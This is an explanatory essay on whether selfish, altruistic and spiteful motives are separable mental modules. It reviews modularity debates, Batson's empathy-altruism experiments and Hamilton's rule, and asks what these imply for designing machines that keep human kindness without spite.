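# Are selfish and altruistic motives separate modules of the human mind?

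## What it would mean for motives to be separate modules

People look after themselves, help one another, and sometimes go out of their way to harm others. Philosophers since Plato have argued over whether people ever help sincerely, and psychologists have studied the question experimentally since the late twentieth century. The underlying question is whether self-regard, kindness and malice come from separate mental mechanisms or from a shared one that weighs everyone's interests together.

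The question now matters in practice because several researchers propose to give machines something like human kindness while leaving out motives that people dislike in each other, such as spite or selfishness. A subtraction proposal of this kind, which copies some human drives into a machine and omits others, can work only if the motives are separable. "Separable" can mean several things, some of them much weaker than the plan requires.

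### What a helper wants

Suppose that Ruth drives an elderly neighbour, Tom, to hospital every Tuesday and loses half a day's pay each time. Whether she is an altruist depends on the definition of altruism. In biology, an organism behaves altruistically when its behaviour lowers its own fitness (roughly, the number of descendants it will have) and raises another's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out, a creature with no beliefs or desires can be an altruist in this evolutionary sense. Ruth probably isn't one, because Tom is eighty and unrelated to her, and the drives don't change anyone's number of descendants.

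Psychological altruism is wanting another's welfare for its own sake, whatever the effect on one's genes or reputation. Ruth is a psychological altruist if she wants Tom to be well, and not as a means to something else she wants. Psychological and evolutionary altruism don't imply each other. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson give the example of parents who want their children to flourish for its own sake. These parents are psychological altruists, yet they usually raise their own fitness by helping their children.

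Selection can also favour helping relatives at the expense of one's own reproduction, because relatives share genes. *The Ways of Altruism* (Piccinini and Schulz 2018) explains this through inclusive fitness, which is an organism's own reproductive success plus its contributions to the success of others, each multiplied by the degree of relatedness. A helping trait spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the recipient's gain in reproductive success and *c* is the helper's loss. Help to a full sibling (*r* = ½) must therefore give the sibling more than twice what the helper loses. The formula doesn't describe the helper's mind, so it cannot show that the helper is secretly selfish. The biologist Michael Ghiselin's line "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed" is memorable partly because it confuses the biological and psychological senses of altruism.

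If Ruth wants her neighbors' respect and believes that driving Tom will win it, she comes to want to drive Tom. Her desire to drive him is instrumental, meaning that she has it as a means to something else. Every chain of instrumental desires has to begin with an ultimate desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake. Psychological egoism is the thesis that all ultimate desires are self-interested. Its opponents claim only that some ultimate desires are for another's welfare, so a single real case would be enough to prove them right.

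Such a case is hard to establish from the outside, because Ruth would act the same way on Tuesdays with either kind of motive. May's *Psychological Egoism* (2011) retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately selfish when he stopped to save some drowning piglets. When challenged, he answered that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had gone on. Any kind act can be given a selfish explanation like this, so the psychologist Daniel Batson designed experiments to distinguish selfish from altruistic motives. But the fact that Ruth acts on her own desire does not show that she is selfish, because the desire may be for someone else's good. Bishop Joseph Butler made essentially this point in 1726.

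Experimental economists often use a looser definition, under which an action is altruistic if it comes from a preference for improving someone else's welfare at some sacrifice to oneself. That preference may be a means to something else. A person who gives money away in a laboratory game can count as altruistic while caring only about how generous she feels afterwards, so measured generosity and psychological altruism need separate evidence.

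### Spite and self-interest

Ruth also has a grudge against a man who once humiliated her. One night she lets down his tyres, at some risk to herself, and she wants nobody ever to know who did it. If her ultimate aim is for him to suffer, her motive is spite, which is neither self-interested nor kind. A self-interested person would care whether his tyres were flat only if she stood to gain from it. Butler also noticed that revenge produces desires to harm another person, and that these desires don't aim at anyone's benefit, including the avenger's.

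Egoism and altruism can both be false. A person whose ultimate desires were all malevolent would be a counterexample to egoism but would not support altruism. "Self-interested" is a wider term than "selfish". May's example is the wish for a well-deserved nap that will inconvenience no one, which is self-interested but not selfish.

Removing spite from a machine is therefore different from removing its self-interest. A machine without spite could still injure people who stood in the way of what it wanted, while one that had lost only its self-interest could still hate. Removing all self-interest would eliminate greed, but also harmless motives such as wanting a nap, and whatever ordinary concern keeps an agent in working order.

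A toy model illustrates the rival view, that all these motives share the same machinery. Suppose that before acting, a person adds her own gain to the other person's gain multiplied by a weight. If the weight is positive, she will sometimes give up some of her own gain to help the other person. If it is zero, she is indifferent to the other person's gain, and if it is negative, she will sometimes give up some of her own gain to hurt them. The same mechanism produces kindness or spite depending on the weight, so the mind has no separate spite component that could be left out.

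### Three meanings of "module"

In *Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) distinguished the broad claim that the mind has faculties from a narrower thesis about one kind of mechanism, which he called a module. He listed nine marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation, a narrow range of inputs and a characteristic way of breaking down, but a system did not need all nine. He considered informational encapsulation the most important, meaning that the system cannot draw on the person's other knowledge while it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of the same length, with arrowheads turned inward on one and outward on the other, look unequal even after the viewer has measured them.

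Fodor found modules in perception and language. He denied that the systems people use to form beliefs and decide what to do are modular, since almost anything a person knows may be relevant to a belief. By this standard, a motive such as altruism is unlikely to be a module. Ruth's decision to drive Tom, for example, can depend on his diagnosis, the traffic, or something he said last week. Some components of altruism may come closer to being modular. A viewer can wince at a wound in a film while knowing that the blood is paint, although wincing is not itself a motive to help.

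Evolutionary psychologists use the word "module" more loosely. Cosmides and Tooby (2013), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, compare the mind to the body, which has separate organs for digesting food, pumping blood and removing poisons. Our ancestors had to choose food, choose mates, avoid predators and deal with cheats, and a program that chose food well would choose mates badly. Cosmides and Tooby therefore expect the mind to contain many programs that are each specialised for one problem, and some more general programs that depend on the specialised ones. As evidence they cite an experiment by Joshua New and colleagues, who showed people pairs of rapidly alternating photographs that differed in one detail. People noticed changes to animals faster and more accurately than changes to buildings, tools or vehicles, although watching cars matters far more to a modern student's survival than watching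 animals such as pigeons.

In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban define a module by its functional specialisation rather than by Fodor's list. On their view, a system can be modular without being automatic or sealed off. They see no use in asking whether a system "is or is not" modular, and prefer to ask what information it takes in and what it does with that information. Steven Pinker, another advocate of the evolutionary approach, would rather drop the word "module". In remarks quoted in *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), he calls it a misleading metaphor and recommends thinking about specialisation instead.

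A subtraction proposal, however, needs a part that can be removed without changing the rest, and a specialised part may not meet that condition. The heart and the liver are highly specialised, but a patient dies without either. The experiment with the photographs suggests that human attention has a part specialised for animals, but it doesn't show whether that part could be removed while leaving the rest of vision as it was.

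To be separate modules, two motives must be separately modifiable. Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, counts two parts of a process as modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. To show this for parts A and B, an experimenter looks for one factor that changes A but not B, and another that changes B but not A. For the purpose of removing a motive, a module is a mental mechanism specialised for one job that can change or disappear while the others keep working.

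A motive can't be assumed to be separately modifiable just because it evolved. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued roughly that a complex organism could not have evolved unless selection could improve one part without disturbing the rest, so a complex evolved mind must consist of separately modifiable parts. James Woodward and Fiona Cowie replied with the example of lungs. Humans have two, and no mutation could easily change that number alone, because lung development depends on the same mechanisms that make the body symmetrical. Growth in one area of the brain likewise tends to bring growth in others. Their objection concerns change over generations, and a programmer changing a mind directly would not be constrained by how embryos develop. But evidence about the particular motives is still needed to show that they can be modified separately.

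### The dispute over the word

Because "modularity" has so many meanings, some evolutionary psychologists want to drop the term. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think that the whole forty-year debate rests on mixing up levels of description. At the intentional level, Ruth is an agent who feels sorry for Tom and decides to help him. At the functional level, there is no Ruth, only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs by if-then rules, some of which together produce the feeling of being Ruth. At the implementational level, there are neurons and chemistry. All three descriptions can be true at once, just as ice cream can be described by its taste or by its molecules.

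Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that Fodor was working at the intentional level, where calling a system sealed off from the rest of what a person knows implies a central self with access to everything else. At the functional level, no mechanism has access to everything, so each is as sealed off as any other, and encapsulation doesn't distinguish one mechanism from another. When evolutionary psychologists said that the mind consists entirely of modules, they meant only that it consists of evolved mechanisms, their by-products and noise, a claim that Pietraszewski and Wertz call "boringly axiomatic". Critics instead pictured a collection of rigid reflexes with nobody in charge, and found the idea absurd. Pietraszewski and Wertz add that mechanisms have no natural size. The digestive system is a mechanism, but so are the small intestine and each of the tiny projections that line it, so there is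 no sensible answer to how many mechanisms a body or a mind contains. They recommend dropping the unqualified word "module" and stating the level of analysis instead.

In *Making sense of the modularity debate*, Egeland (2024) accepts that people have used the word "modularity" inconsistently but denies that they are talking past each other. He shows that many writers on both sides have used it to mean domain specificity, in which a mechanism handles only a narrow class of information, rather than encapsulation or specialisation alone. Barrett and Kurzban themselves treat domain specificity as a necessary consequence of specialisation. The idea requires no central self, so people can really disagree about whether the mind also contains mechanisms with a broad range. Some also disagree about whether each mechanism has its own neural circuitry. Darwin's theory does not entail an answer to either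 question. Egeland wants researchers to name the level and the property they have in mind, then derive a prediction that could fail.

He also passes on a warning from Daniel Nettle and Thom Scott-Phillips that the mind need not have a separate mechanism for each biological theory of helping. Biologists explain aid to relatives with one theory, for instance, and favours exchanged between strangers with another. But Ruth might use the same mechanism to help her brother and her neighbour, even if selection favoured the two kinds of help for different reasons.

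Egeland has the better case on the question of removal. Someone who wants to remove spite needs to know whether it has its own mechanisms, and they can't learn that from tidier vocabulary. But his criticism doesn't refute the remark about scale. Two motives might have separate triggers and share everything downstream, in which case they are separable at one scale but not at another.

### How researchers test for separateness

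The classic evidence for separate modules comes from brain damage that changes one ability and spares another. This pattern is called a dissociation, and experimental manipulations can also produce it. Some patients can no longer recognise faces, and others can no longer see colour or motion, while much of the rest of their thinking can remain normal. A single dissociation is weak evidence, because the lost ability may just have been more demanding. A tired student may fail at long division and still add correctly, but this doesn't show that the two skills use separate modules.

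Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which a second case shows the reverse pattern. Sternberg describes an example from an experiment by Lotfi Merabet and colleagues. Participants felt raised dots with their fingers and judged either how rough the surface was or how far apart the dots were. Magnetic pulses over the cortex that processes touch impaired judgements of roughness but hardly affected those of distance. Pulses over the occipital cortex, an area at the back of the head that mainly processes vision, had the opposite effect.

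Sternberg points out that each judgement involves moving the fingers, forming an impression of the surface, picking out the relevant dimension and turning it into a number. The experiment shows that at least one of those steps depends on different tissue in the two tasks, but it doesn't show which one, or that either task divides into modular steps. The same caution applies to motives. If one patient stops giving to charity and another stops bargaining for himself, the two tasks dissociate, but the fault might lie in noticing need, imagining consequences, caring about money, or some other process that the tasks draw on unequally.

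A double dissociation can also appear where there is only one mechanism. In the toy model, with invented numbers, a person can give up 1 to give a friend 4, or give up 1 to take 10 from someone who has insulted her, and she acts whenever the weighted total is above zero. She will help anyone whose weight is above 0.25 and harm anyone whose weight is below −0.1. An insult lowers a person's weight by 0.6. Damage could raise the baseline weight in one patient and lower it in another.

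| | Weight on friend | Weight on offender | Helps the friend? | Harms the offender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 0.4 | −0.2 | yes | yes |
| Patient A | 0.8 | 0.2 | yes | no |
| Patient B | 0.1 | −0.5 | no | yes |

Patient A has kindness without spite and patient B has spite without kindness, which is a perfect double dissociation, yet the two differ in only one number. An engineer who copied this mind could remove the spite by deleting the drop of 0.6. But the weight it gives the offender would then stay at 0.4, and the machine would keep making sacrifices to benefit people who mistreat it.

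Claims that an ability is "spared" need as much scrutiny as claims that it is lost, because a test that finds no significant change may have been too small to detect one. Sternberg illustrates this with a study by Allen Osman and colleagues, who used electrical activity over the motor cortex to time two processes, choosing which hand to use and deciding whether to respond at all. An awkward pairing of stimulus and hand lengthened the choice of hand by 121 milliseconds and the decision to respond by about 3. Making the go signal harder to tell from the stop signal lengthened the decision by 43 milliseconds and the choice by 2.5. This pattern is about as clean as such data get, but with six participants, the true size of the 2.5-millisecond effect could have been as large as 15 milliseconds. Studies of rare brain damage often have few patients too, so a report that a patient's generosity was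 unaffected may miss a sizable change.

Another error is to infer a motive from a brain scan that shows a region becoming active. Most sizeable regions of the cortex take part in many tasks. The patch that researchers once thought was devoted to faces also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, long associated with producing speech, plays a part in recognising actions and imagining movements. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes, is active when people value many kinds of options. Activity there while Ruth decides about Tuesday could reflect the value she places on Tom's comfort, on her reputation, or on the pay she will lose. Even if two motives activate the same region, they may not share machinery, since each may rely on different cells within it. Henson (2011), in a reply to Sternberg, is more hopeful about scanners, which take many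 measurements where a reaction-time experiment takes one. But he says that scans can reveal modules of the mind only to the extent that separate processors in the brain imply separate processes in the mind.

### Four conditions for safe removal

For a designer to leave out an unwanted human motive and keep the wanted ones intact, four things have to be true.

1. The unwanted motive has machinery of its own.
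2. The wanted motives do not use that machinery when they operate.
3. The wanted motives do not need that machinery in order to develop.
4. The separation holds in the artificial learner.

Studies of adults with brain damage provide evidence mainly about machinery and its operation. They provide much less about development, because an adult who loses part of the brain has already learned whatever that part helped her to learn. Piccinini and Schulz's work suggests why this limitation matters. They classify desires by what they are for and, separately, by the mechanism that produced them. Some desires to help may come from an innate disposition, as when a baby's cry sets off an urge to soothe it. Others may come from learning by reward, an ancient mechanism that even sea slugs have and that evolved to benefit its owner. Perhaps Ruth helped as a child because adults praised her, and over the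 years came to want other people's welfare for its own sake. She would now be kind even without praise, though she might never have become kind if she had never had an appetite for it.

It is an open question how much of human kindness begins with rewards and punishments. May cites findings by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello that children as young as fourteen months spontaneously help a person who seems to need it, which is early for rewards and punishments to fully explain their helping. May notes that the finding does not show what the children ultimately want. It is also compatible with reward shaping and extending a concern that was there from the start.

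The last condition would remain even if neuroscientists settled every question about people. An innate drive is a built-in source of reward or aversion from which learned wants develop. Its counterpart in an artificial agent is a term in the reward function, the formula that scores the agent's behaviour while it learns. A programmer can easily delete a term, but what the agent comes to want depends on the remaining terms and on the surroundings in which it learns. An agent that has never been rewarded for hurting anyone may still learn that hurting a rival helps it get other rewards. Its wish to hurt the rival would be instrumental, unlike Ruth's wish about the tyres, which was ultimate, but the harm to the rival would be the same. The agent may also store what it learns differently from the brain, so that two motives with separate circuits in people share connections in the machine.

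## Experiments on whether people help for another's sake

If people always help others ultimately to benefit themselves, the mind has no altruistic motive that could be a separate module, and a designer who copied human kindness into a machine would be copying an indirect form of self-interest. Batson and his colleagues have spent four decades testing whether all helping is ultimately selfish.

The experiments concern helping that starts with an emotion. Empathic concern is warm feeling for a person in need, and includes sympathy, compassion and tenderness. Personal distress is one's own discomfort at seeing someone suffer. Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathic concern makes people desire the other person's welfare as an end in itself. Aquinas and Adam Smith were in the minority in holding similar views. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center,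 2009) quotes La Rochefoucauld for the orthodox view that even the most disinterested love is "a kind of bargain". In *Evidence for Altruism* (1991), Batson and Shaw challenge the assumption that all intentional helping is egoistic, but they don't claim that all of it is altruistic. They expect people to have several motives for helping.

Egoists can accept that empathy makes people more helpful. Ruth may find her pity for Tom painful and drive him to hospital to end that pain. An experimenter therefore has to let people get what they selfishly want without helping, and then see whether those who feel empathy help anyway.

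### The Elaine experiment

In 1981, Batson and colleagues asked 44 women taking introductory psychology to watch another student, Elaine, work at a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The observers believed they were watching her live over closed-circuit television, but Elaine was working with the experimenters and the broadcast was a scripted recording. After her second trial, she explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and an assistant suggested that the observer might be willing to take her place.

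People tend to feel more for those who resemble them, so the experimenters varied empathy with a questionnaire on values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers either closely matched the observer's own or were very different. The experimenters also varied how easily the observer could escape. If they refused to swap, some observers could leave at once, while others would have to watch eight more trials.

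According to the aversive-arousal reduction hypothesis, empathy moves people to help only to end their own discomfort. If so, an observer who is free to leave should leave, however sorry she feels for Elaine. But if she has an ultimate desire for Elaine's welfare, leaving won't satisfy it, so she should offer to swap places even when she could leave. Both hypotheses predict that observers with little empathy will help mainly when escape is hard. For observers with high empathy and an easy escape, the egoistic hypothesis predicts that few will help, while Batson's predicts that most will.

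| Agreed to take Elaine's place | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| High empathy | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

Ten of the eleven observers in the decisive group offered to take the shocks. With so few people, this result alone is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 59 per cent to nearly 100. Even 59 per cent is well above the rate egoism predicts. The difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one person, so it is not evidence of a real difference.

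A second experiment in the same year manipulated the emotions more directly. All the observers took a placebo, and the experimenters told some that it would make them feel warm and sensitive and others that it would make them uneasy. Observers who attributed their warmth to the pill thought they mainly felt distress at Elaine's plight, and they tended to leave when they could. Those who attributed their uneasiness to the pill thought they mainly felt sympathy, and they tended to help even when escape was easy.

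In a 1983 experiment, however, even observers who reported a good deal of empathy tended to help only when escape was hard. The researchers had described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", the highest of four levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this result is compatible with the empathy-altruism hypothesis, since a person can want Elaine's suffering to end for its own sake and want even more to avoid a series of painful shocks.

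A more serious difficulty is that leaving the room may not end the discomfort. Someone who abandoned her own mother in grave distress would hardly expect to stop thinking about her. If observers with high empathy expected to keep thinking about Elaine, even a purely selfish one would have helped her when escape was easy, so helping in that condition wouldn't distinguish selfish from altruistic motives. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to expect that they would soon forget the person in need and others to expect that they would remember. Higher empathy was associated with more helping in both groups, so a wish to escape one's own thoughts probably doesn't explain much of the helping in experiments like these.

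### Sadness, guilt and reward

The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed that people help for a different selfish reason, to cheer themselves up. He argued that pity makes people sad and that adults have learned that helping someone lifts their mood. An observer may stay sad after she leaves, so she might help Elaine even when she is free to go. In 1987 he and his colleagues adapted the Elaine experiment, giving some observers unexpected praise or money before asking them to help. In another experiment they gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, which implied that helping could not improve it. In both cases high-empathy participants helped less, which is what we would expect if they were helping to relieve their own sadness.

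Critics replied that money or a strange drug might have distracted people from the victim. Batson and colleagues (1989) avoided the distraction by telling some participants that they would soon watch a film that was sure to cheer them up. If these participants had only wanted a better mood, they could have waited for the film. Those with high empathy helped as often as those who expected no such film. In a 1990 study by John Dovidio and colleagues, participants took the perspective of a young woman on one of her two problems, and then had a chance to help her. Empathy increased helping only with the problem that had aroused it, whereas a person who just wanted to feel better could have helped with either.

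Guilt is harder to test because people can feel it even when no one is watching. In 1988 Batson and colleagues gave some participants an excuse not to help by showing them that most people asked earlier had refused. The excuse reduced helping among participants with little empathy, but made little difference among those with a lot. In a further experiment, participants named the ink colours of words while deciding whether to help. People do this more slowly when a word relates to something already on their minds. Among high-empathy participants, the more helpful ones were slower on words about the victim's need, but not on words about reward or punishment.

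Other people can also reward someone for helping or punish them for refusing. Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) had students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student from out of state who hoped to find a friend. They asked some students to imagine how she felt and others to read objectively. The students could then volunteer to spend time with her. For some, sealed envelopes and anonymous questionnaires kept any refusal from being traced to them, and Janet would not learn that anyone had asked them. The others knew that the experimenter and Janet would both learn their decision. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than the objective readers did, in both the private and public conditions.

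Another of the 1988 experiments tested whether people help for reward. Participants expected to be able to spare a peer some shocks by doing a task. Some then lost the chance to do it, and sometimes the experimenters cancelled the peer's shocks before anyone had helped. People who help for the credit should feel best after earning it, but high-empathy participants felt about equally good whenever the peer escaped the shocks, whether or not they had helped. An egoist can answer that they enjoy good news about other people. Batson's group tested this in 1991 by offering participants the chance to hear a second interview with a person in need, and telling them the odds that her life would have improved by then. If high-empathy participants were looking for good news, they should have been keener to listen when the odds were higher, but they weren't.

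Each of these experiments removes one selfish incentive and leaves others in place. Secrecy protects Ruth from her neighbours' disapproval but not from guilt, and an excuse protects her from guilt but not from sadness, so a helper with several selfish aims might look altruistic in every experiment. Batson replies that no combination of the known egoistic explanations fits all the results. If the incentives add up, removing any one of them should reduce helping at least a little. This is a fair reply, but many of the experiments had only a few dozen participants, and studies that small can easily miss a moderate drop in helping. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against any single selfish explanation but weaker evidence against a mixture.

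### Oneness with the other person

In his second challenge, in 1997, Cialdini suggested that people who take another's perspective or feel close to her partly merge her with themselves, so helping her is also helping themselves. In three studies, he and his colleagues asked students how they would respond to people in trouble, ranging from near-strangers to close relatives. The students also chose which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best showed their relationship to the person, and rated how far they would call the two of them "we". When the researchers took these ratings of oneness into account, empathic concern no longer predicted helping.

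Batson and colleagues replied the same year that the studies had methodological faults, and ran two experiments designed to avoid them. They measured merging with the circles, similarity ratings, and comparisons of how participants described themselves and the other person. Empathy again increased helping, and merging did not explain the increase.

Even if oneness did predict helping, the helping might not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sophia, who at thirty saves money for herself at seventy. She is looking after herself, because the older woman will literally be her. Two people with identical tastes are still two people, and one who gives to the other gives something away. For oneness to make helping egoistic, the helper would have to believe that she and the other person are literally the same person, and May observes that anyone who really believed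 this would be deluded. A student who picks two overlapping circles to represent herself and her sister may mean only that she cares about her sister, so the overlap could measure how much weight she gives her sister's welfare.

### Does imagining another's feelings raise concern?

Many of these experiments manipulated empathy through instructions that Ezra Stotland introduced in 1969. One group imagines how a person in need feels, and the other tries to remain objective. The first group usually reports more empathic concern, but comparing the two groups can't show whether imagining raises concern or objectivity lowers it. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) separated these possibilities with a meta-analysis of experiments that had a third group, which received no such instructions. It covers 177 comparisons from 85 papers and expresses each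 difference in standard deviations.

Participants who tried to remain objective reported 0.45 standard deviations less empathic concern than participants without instructions (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.55). Participants who imagined the other person's feelings reported only 0.08 more (−0.02 to 0.17). So the instructions in these experiments probably reduced empathic concern in the "low empathy" groups and left the "high empathy" groups in a normal state of mind.

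The traditional comparison of imagining with remaining objective found an average difference in concern of 0.68 across 107 results, but these show signs of publication bias. Only 40 per cent of the studies were large enough to detect the likely effect reliably, yet 84 per cent reported a significant one. One correction, which estimates the result of a perfectly precise study, reduced the difference to 0.05. McAuliffe and colleagues think this correction is too large. Imagining appears to leave concern about the same as it would have been anyway, and remaining objective lowers it moderately, so the difference between the two should also be moderate.

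They draw a hopeful conclusion from this. If people feel empathic concern without prompting, the altruistic motive also exists outside the laboratory and probably plays a part in much everyday help. As they say, this conclusion depends on the empathy-altruism hypothesis being true. They do not dwell on another problem. An instruction to stay detached may suggest to participants that the experimenter doesn't expect them to help, so they might help less for reasons that have little to do with empathy. This doubt applies to the Janet experiment but not to the first Elaine experiment, which varied empathy through similarity.

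Later studies confirm the link between empathy and helping more firmly than they confirm its cause. A preregistered online experiment by McAuliffe and colleagues in 2018, with 680 participants, clearly supported the link. Researchers who repeated the Janet experiment in 2024 called the outcome a partially successful replication. They were unsure when perspective-taking promotes helping, and whether their findings extend beyond female undergraduates of around 1986. Others have cited the same study as a failure to replicate. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* reports three experiments in which 1,188 participants learned by trial and error which of two options was better for a real person in need. Neither manipulating empathy nor manipulating whether others would judge the participants affected how well they learned. Participants who felt more concern may have learned somewhat better, but the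 individual experiments gave mixed evidence. Learning on someone's behalf differs from offering to help them, so the result limits how far empathy's effects extend but doesn't contradict Batson's main finding.

### Motives that are neither selfish nor altruistic

Batson has defended his conclusion with Sherlock Holmes's rule that when you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. The rule works only if the list of possible explanations is complete. Some people believe that God sees everything they do, including a refusal sealed in an envelope. If they also believe that he is especially angry with people who ignore someone they pity, a fear of divine punishment would produce the same results as altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has systematically tested this explanation.

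Even if every selfish explanation failed, that would not show that people help altruistically. Ruth may drive Tom because she believes that neighbours ought to help each other and wants to do what she ought for its own sake. Batson calls such a motive principlism when the rule is moral, and he concedes that there is no clear evidence for or against it. Societies also have many rules that few people would call moral, and any of them might produce an ultimate desire to comply.

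Some helping may not come from an ultimate desire. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett (2015) distinguish actions chosen for their expected results from habits, which persist because they brought rewards earlier in life, and from innate responses, which persist because they benefited our ancestors. A man who holds doors open out of habit may want nothing in particular for the people behind him. So removing an agent's selfish goals would not necessarily remove the habits those goals helped to form.

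### Would evolution have produced altruistic parents?

In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson tried to avoid the endless list of rival explanations by asking what kind of motive natural selection would be likely to give a parent whose children need care. They compared a hedonistic parent with an altruistic one. The hedonist has only two ultimate desires, to feel pleasure and to avoid pain. When she sees that her child is in danger, she feels bad, believes that rescuing the child will make her feel better, and acts. The altruist sees the danger, wants the child to be safe for its own sake, and acts.

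A hedonistic motive can fail in more ways. The parent may not feel bad, or she may discover that a drink relieves the feeling with less effort than a rescue. Sober and Wilson compare an organism that must avoid oxygen and could detect either oxygen or its own depth in the water. If oxygen is usually more plentiful near the surface, depth is a useful guide, but an organism that relies on it will make mistakes whenever depth doesn't match the oxygen level. They add that a desire for the child's welfare would have been easy for evolution to supply and would take few resources to maintain, since a hedonistic parent already needs beliefs about how the child is doing.

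They expected evolution to produce parents with both motives, because two routes to the same behaviour are safer than one. Suppose, for illustration, that a parent has noticed the danger and that each later step works 95 per cent of the time. The altruistic route has one such step, forming the desire, so it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The hedonistic route needs both the feeling and the belief, so it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A parent with both routes fails only if both fail, which happens about once in 200 cases if the failures are independent. Most of the advantage depends on that independence, because the second route adds little if the same fault, such as exhaustion, disables both. On this reading, the argument favours both a second motive and some separation between the mechanisms behind the two.

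The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that the argument treats the hedonist's belief that helping her child is the way to stop feeling bad as an ordinary one, which she might lose or revise in the light of experience. Some mental states guide behaviour much as beliefs do but are encapsulated in Fodor's sense, meaning that a person's other beliefs have little effect on them. The rules that let her recognise a grammatical sentence are an example. If natural selection had fixed the hedonist's belief in every parent in this way, hedonists might be as reliable as altruists in helping their children. Stich's objection shows that reliability alone can't settle whether parents are hedonists without knowing how the parental mind is built. Researchers can study that more directly in animals that care for their young.

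Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, also questions whether altruism needs a purely evolutionary explanation. He grants for the sake of argument that Batson's participants were altruists, but points out that they were all American and almost all college students. Altruism might be common in some cultures and rare in others, like skill at throwing an American football. To explain how that could happen, he imagines Emma, who obeys her community's rules as a child because she fears God's punishment. She later loses her faith but still wants to obey some of the rules for their own sake. If natural selection has equipped people to absorb local rules in this way, as the philosopher Chandra Sripada has proposed, then a community whose rules require helping others will raise people with an ultimate desire to help.

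However, Emma may not have become an altruist. She is one only if she has come to want the other person to be well, and if she wants to follow the rule instead, she is a principlist. Warneken and Tomasello's experiments with toddlers suggest that some helping starts earlier, though they don't show what the children ultimately want. Eighteen-month-olds would cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult had dropped, even if they had to leave a new toy. Rewarding children for helping could make them less inclined to help afterwards.

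### One mechanism with two aims

Even if Batson is right that the observers who took Elaine's place wanted her suffering to end for its own sake, their brains could still have used a single mechanism to weigh her suffering against their own. Some invented numbers illustrate this in the toy model, where a person multiplies another's gain by a weight. Swapping places would spare Elaine 10 units of pain and inflict 4 on the observer. The observer gives Elaine's gain a weight of 0.6 if the two are similar and 0.1 if they are dissimilar. Watching the remaining trials would cause any observer 5 units of distress, which she can avoid by swapping or, if escape is easy, by leaving.

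An observer with high empathy gives Elaine's relief a value of 6, which is more than the 4 she gives to avoiding the shocks herself, so she swaps even if she is free to leave. An observer with low empathy gives Elaine's relief a value of only 1, so she swaps only if she would otherwise have to watch, which raises the total to 6. If the shocks are more painful and avoiding them has a value of 9, the high-empathy observer also helps only if escape is hard, as happened in 1983. In this model, the observer has an ultimate concern for Elaine, because Elaine's relief counts in the sum without being a means to anything else. But the model has no altruism module, because a single calculation includes both people's interests.

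The experiments are also compatible with separate mechanisms. Empathic concern and personal distress lead to different behaviour when escape is easy, possibly because different systems produce them. Brain-imaging work on empathic concern provides more direct evidence about this than the number of people who volunteer to help. McAuliffe and colleagues consider two accounts of how concern arises without prompting. The sight of suffering may trigger it automatically, which would make it resemble one of Fodor's modules, or people may routinely make an effort to take the sufferer's perspective. Some components of empathy weaken when people do another mental task at the same time, which fits the second account better, though both may be true in different situations.

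Self-interest can also influence people before they feel any concern. People often avoid situations that they expect to arouse their empathy, particularly when helping would demand a lot of them. Someone who crosses the street to avoid a beggar may do so precisely because she sincerely wants to help those she pities. In the toy model, an agent that gave no weight to its own losses and any positive weight to Elaine's welfare would take her place however painful the shocks. Its concern for her would be the same as before, but without self-interest to oppose that concern, a weight of 0.1 would lead to the same sacrifice as a weight of 0.6.

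## How people recognise siblings and weigh their welfare

In the toy model, whether someone helps depends on the weight she gives to the other person's gain, but the model doesn't explain where the weight comes from. Evolutionary psychologists have a detailed answer for siblings. They propose that people recognise siblings by certain cues, that the mind estimates kinship from those cues, and that this estimate controls particular motives.

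### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the condition for helping relatives, *rb* > *c*, in 1964, and biologists call it Hamilton's rule. Suppose sharing food lowers a woman's reproductive success by 1 unit (*c*) and raises the recipient's by 3 (*b*). If the recipient is her full brother (*r* = ½), *rb* is 1.5, so selection favours sharing. If he is her half-brother (*r* = ¼), *rb* is 0.75, so selection works against it. For selection to favour sharing with a first cousin (*r* = ⅛), the cousin would have to gain more than 8 units.

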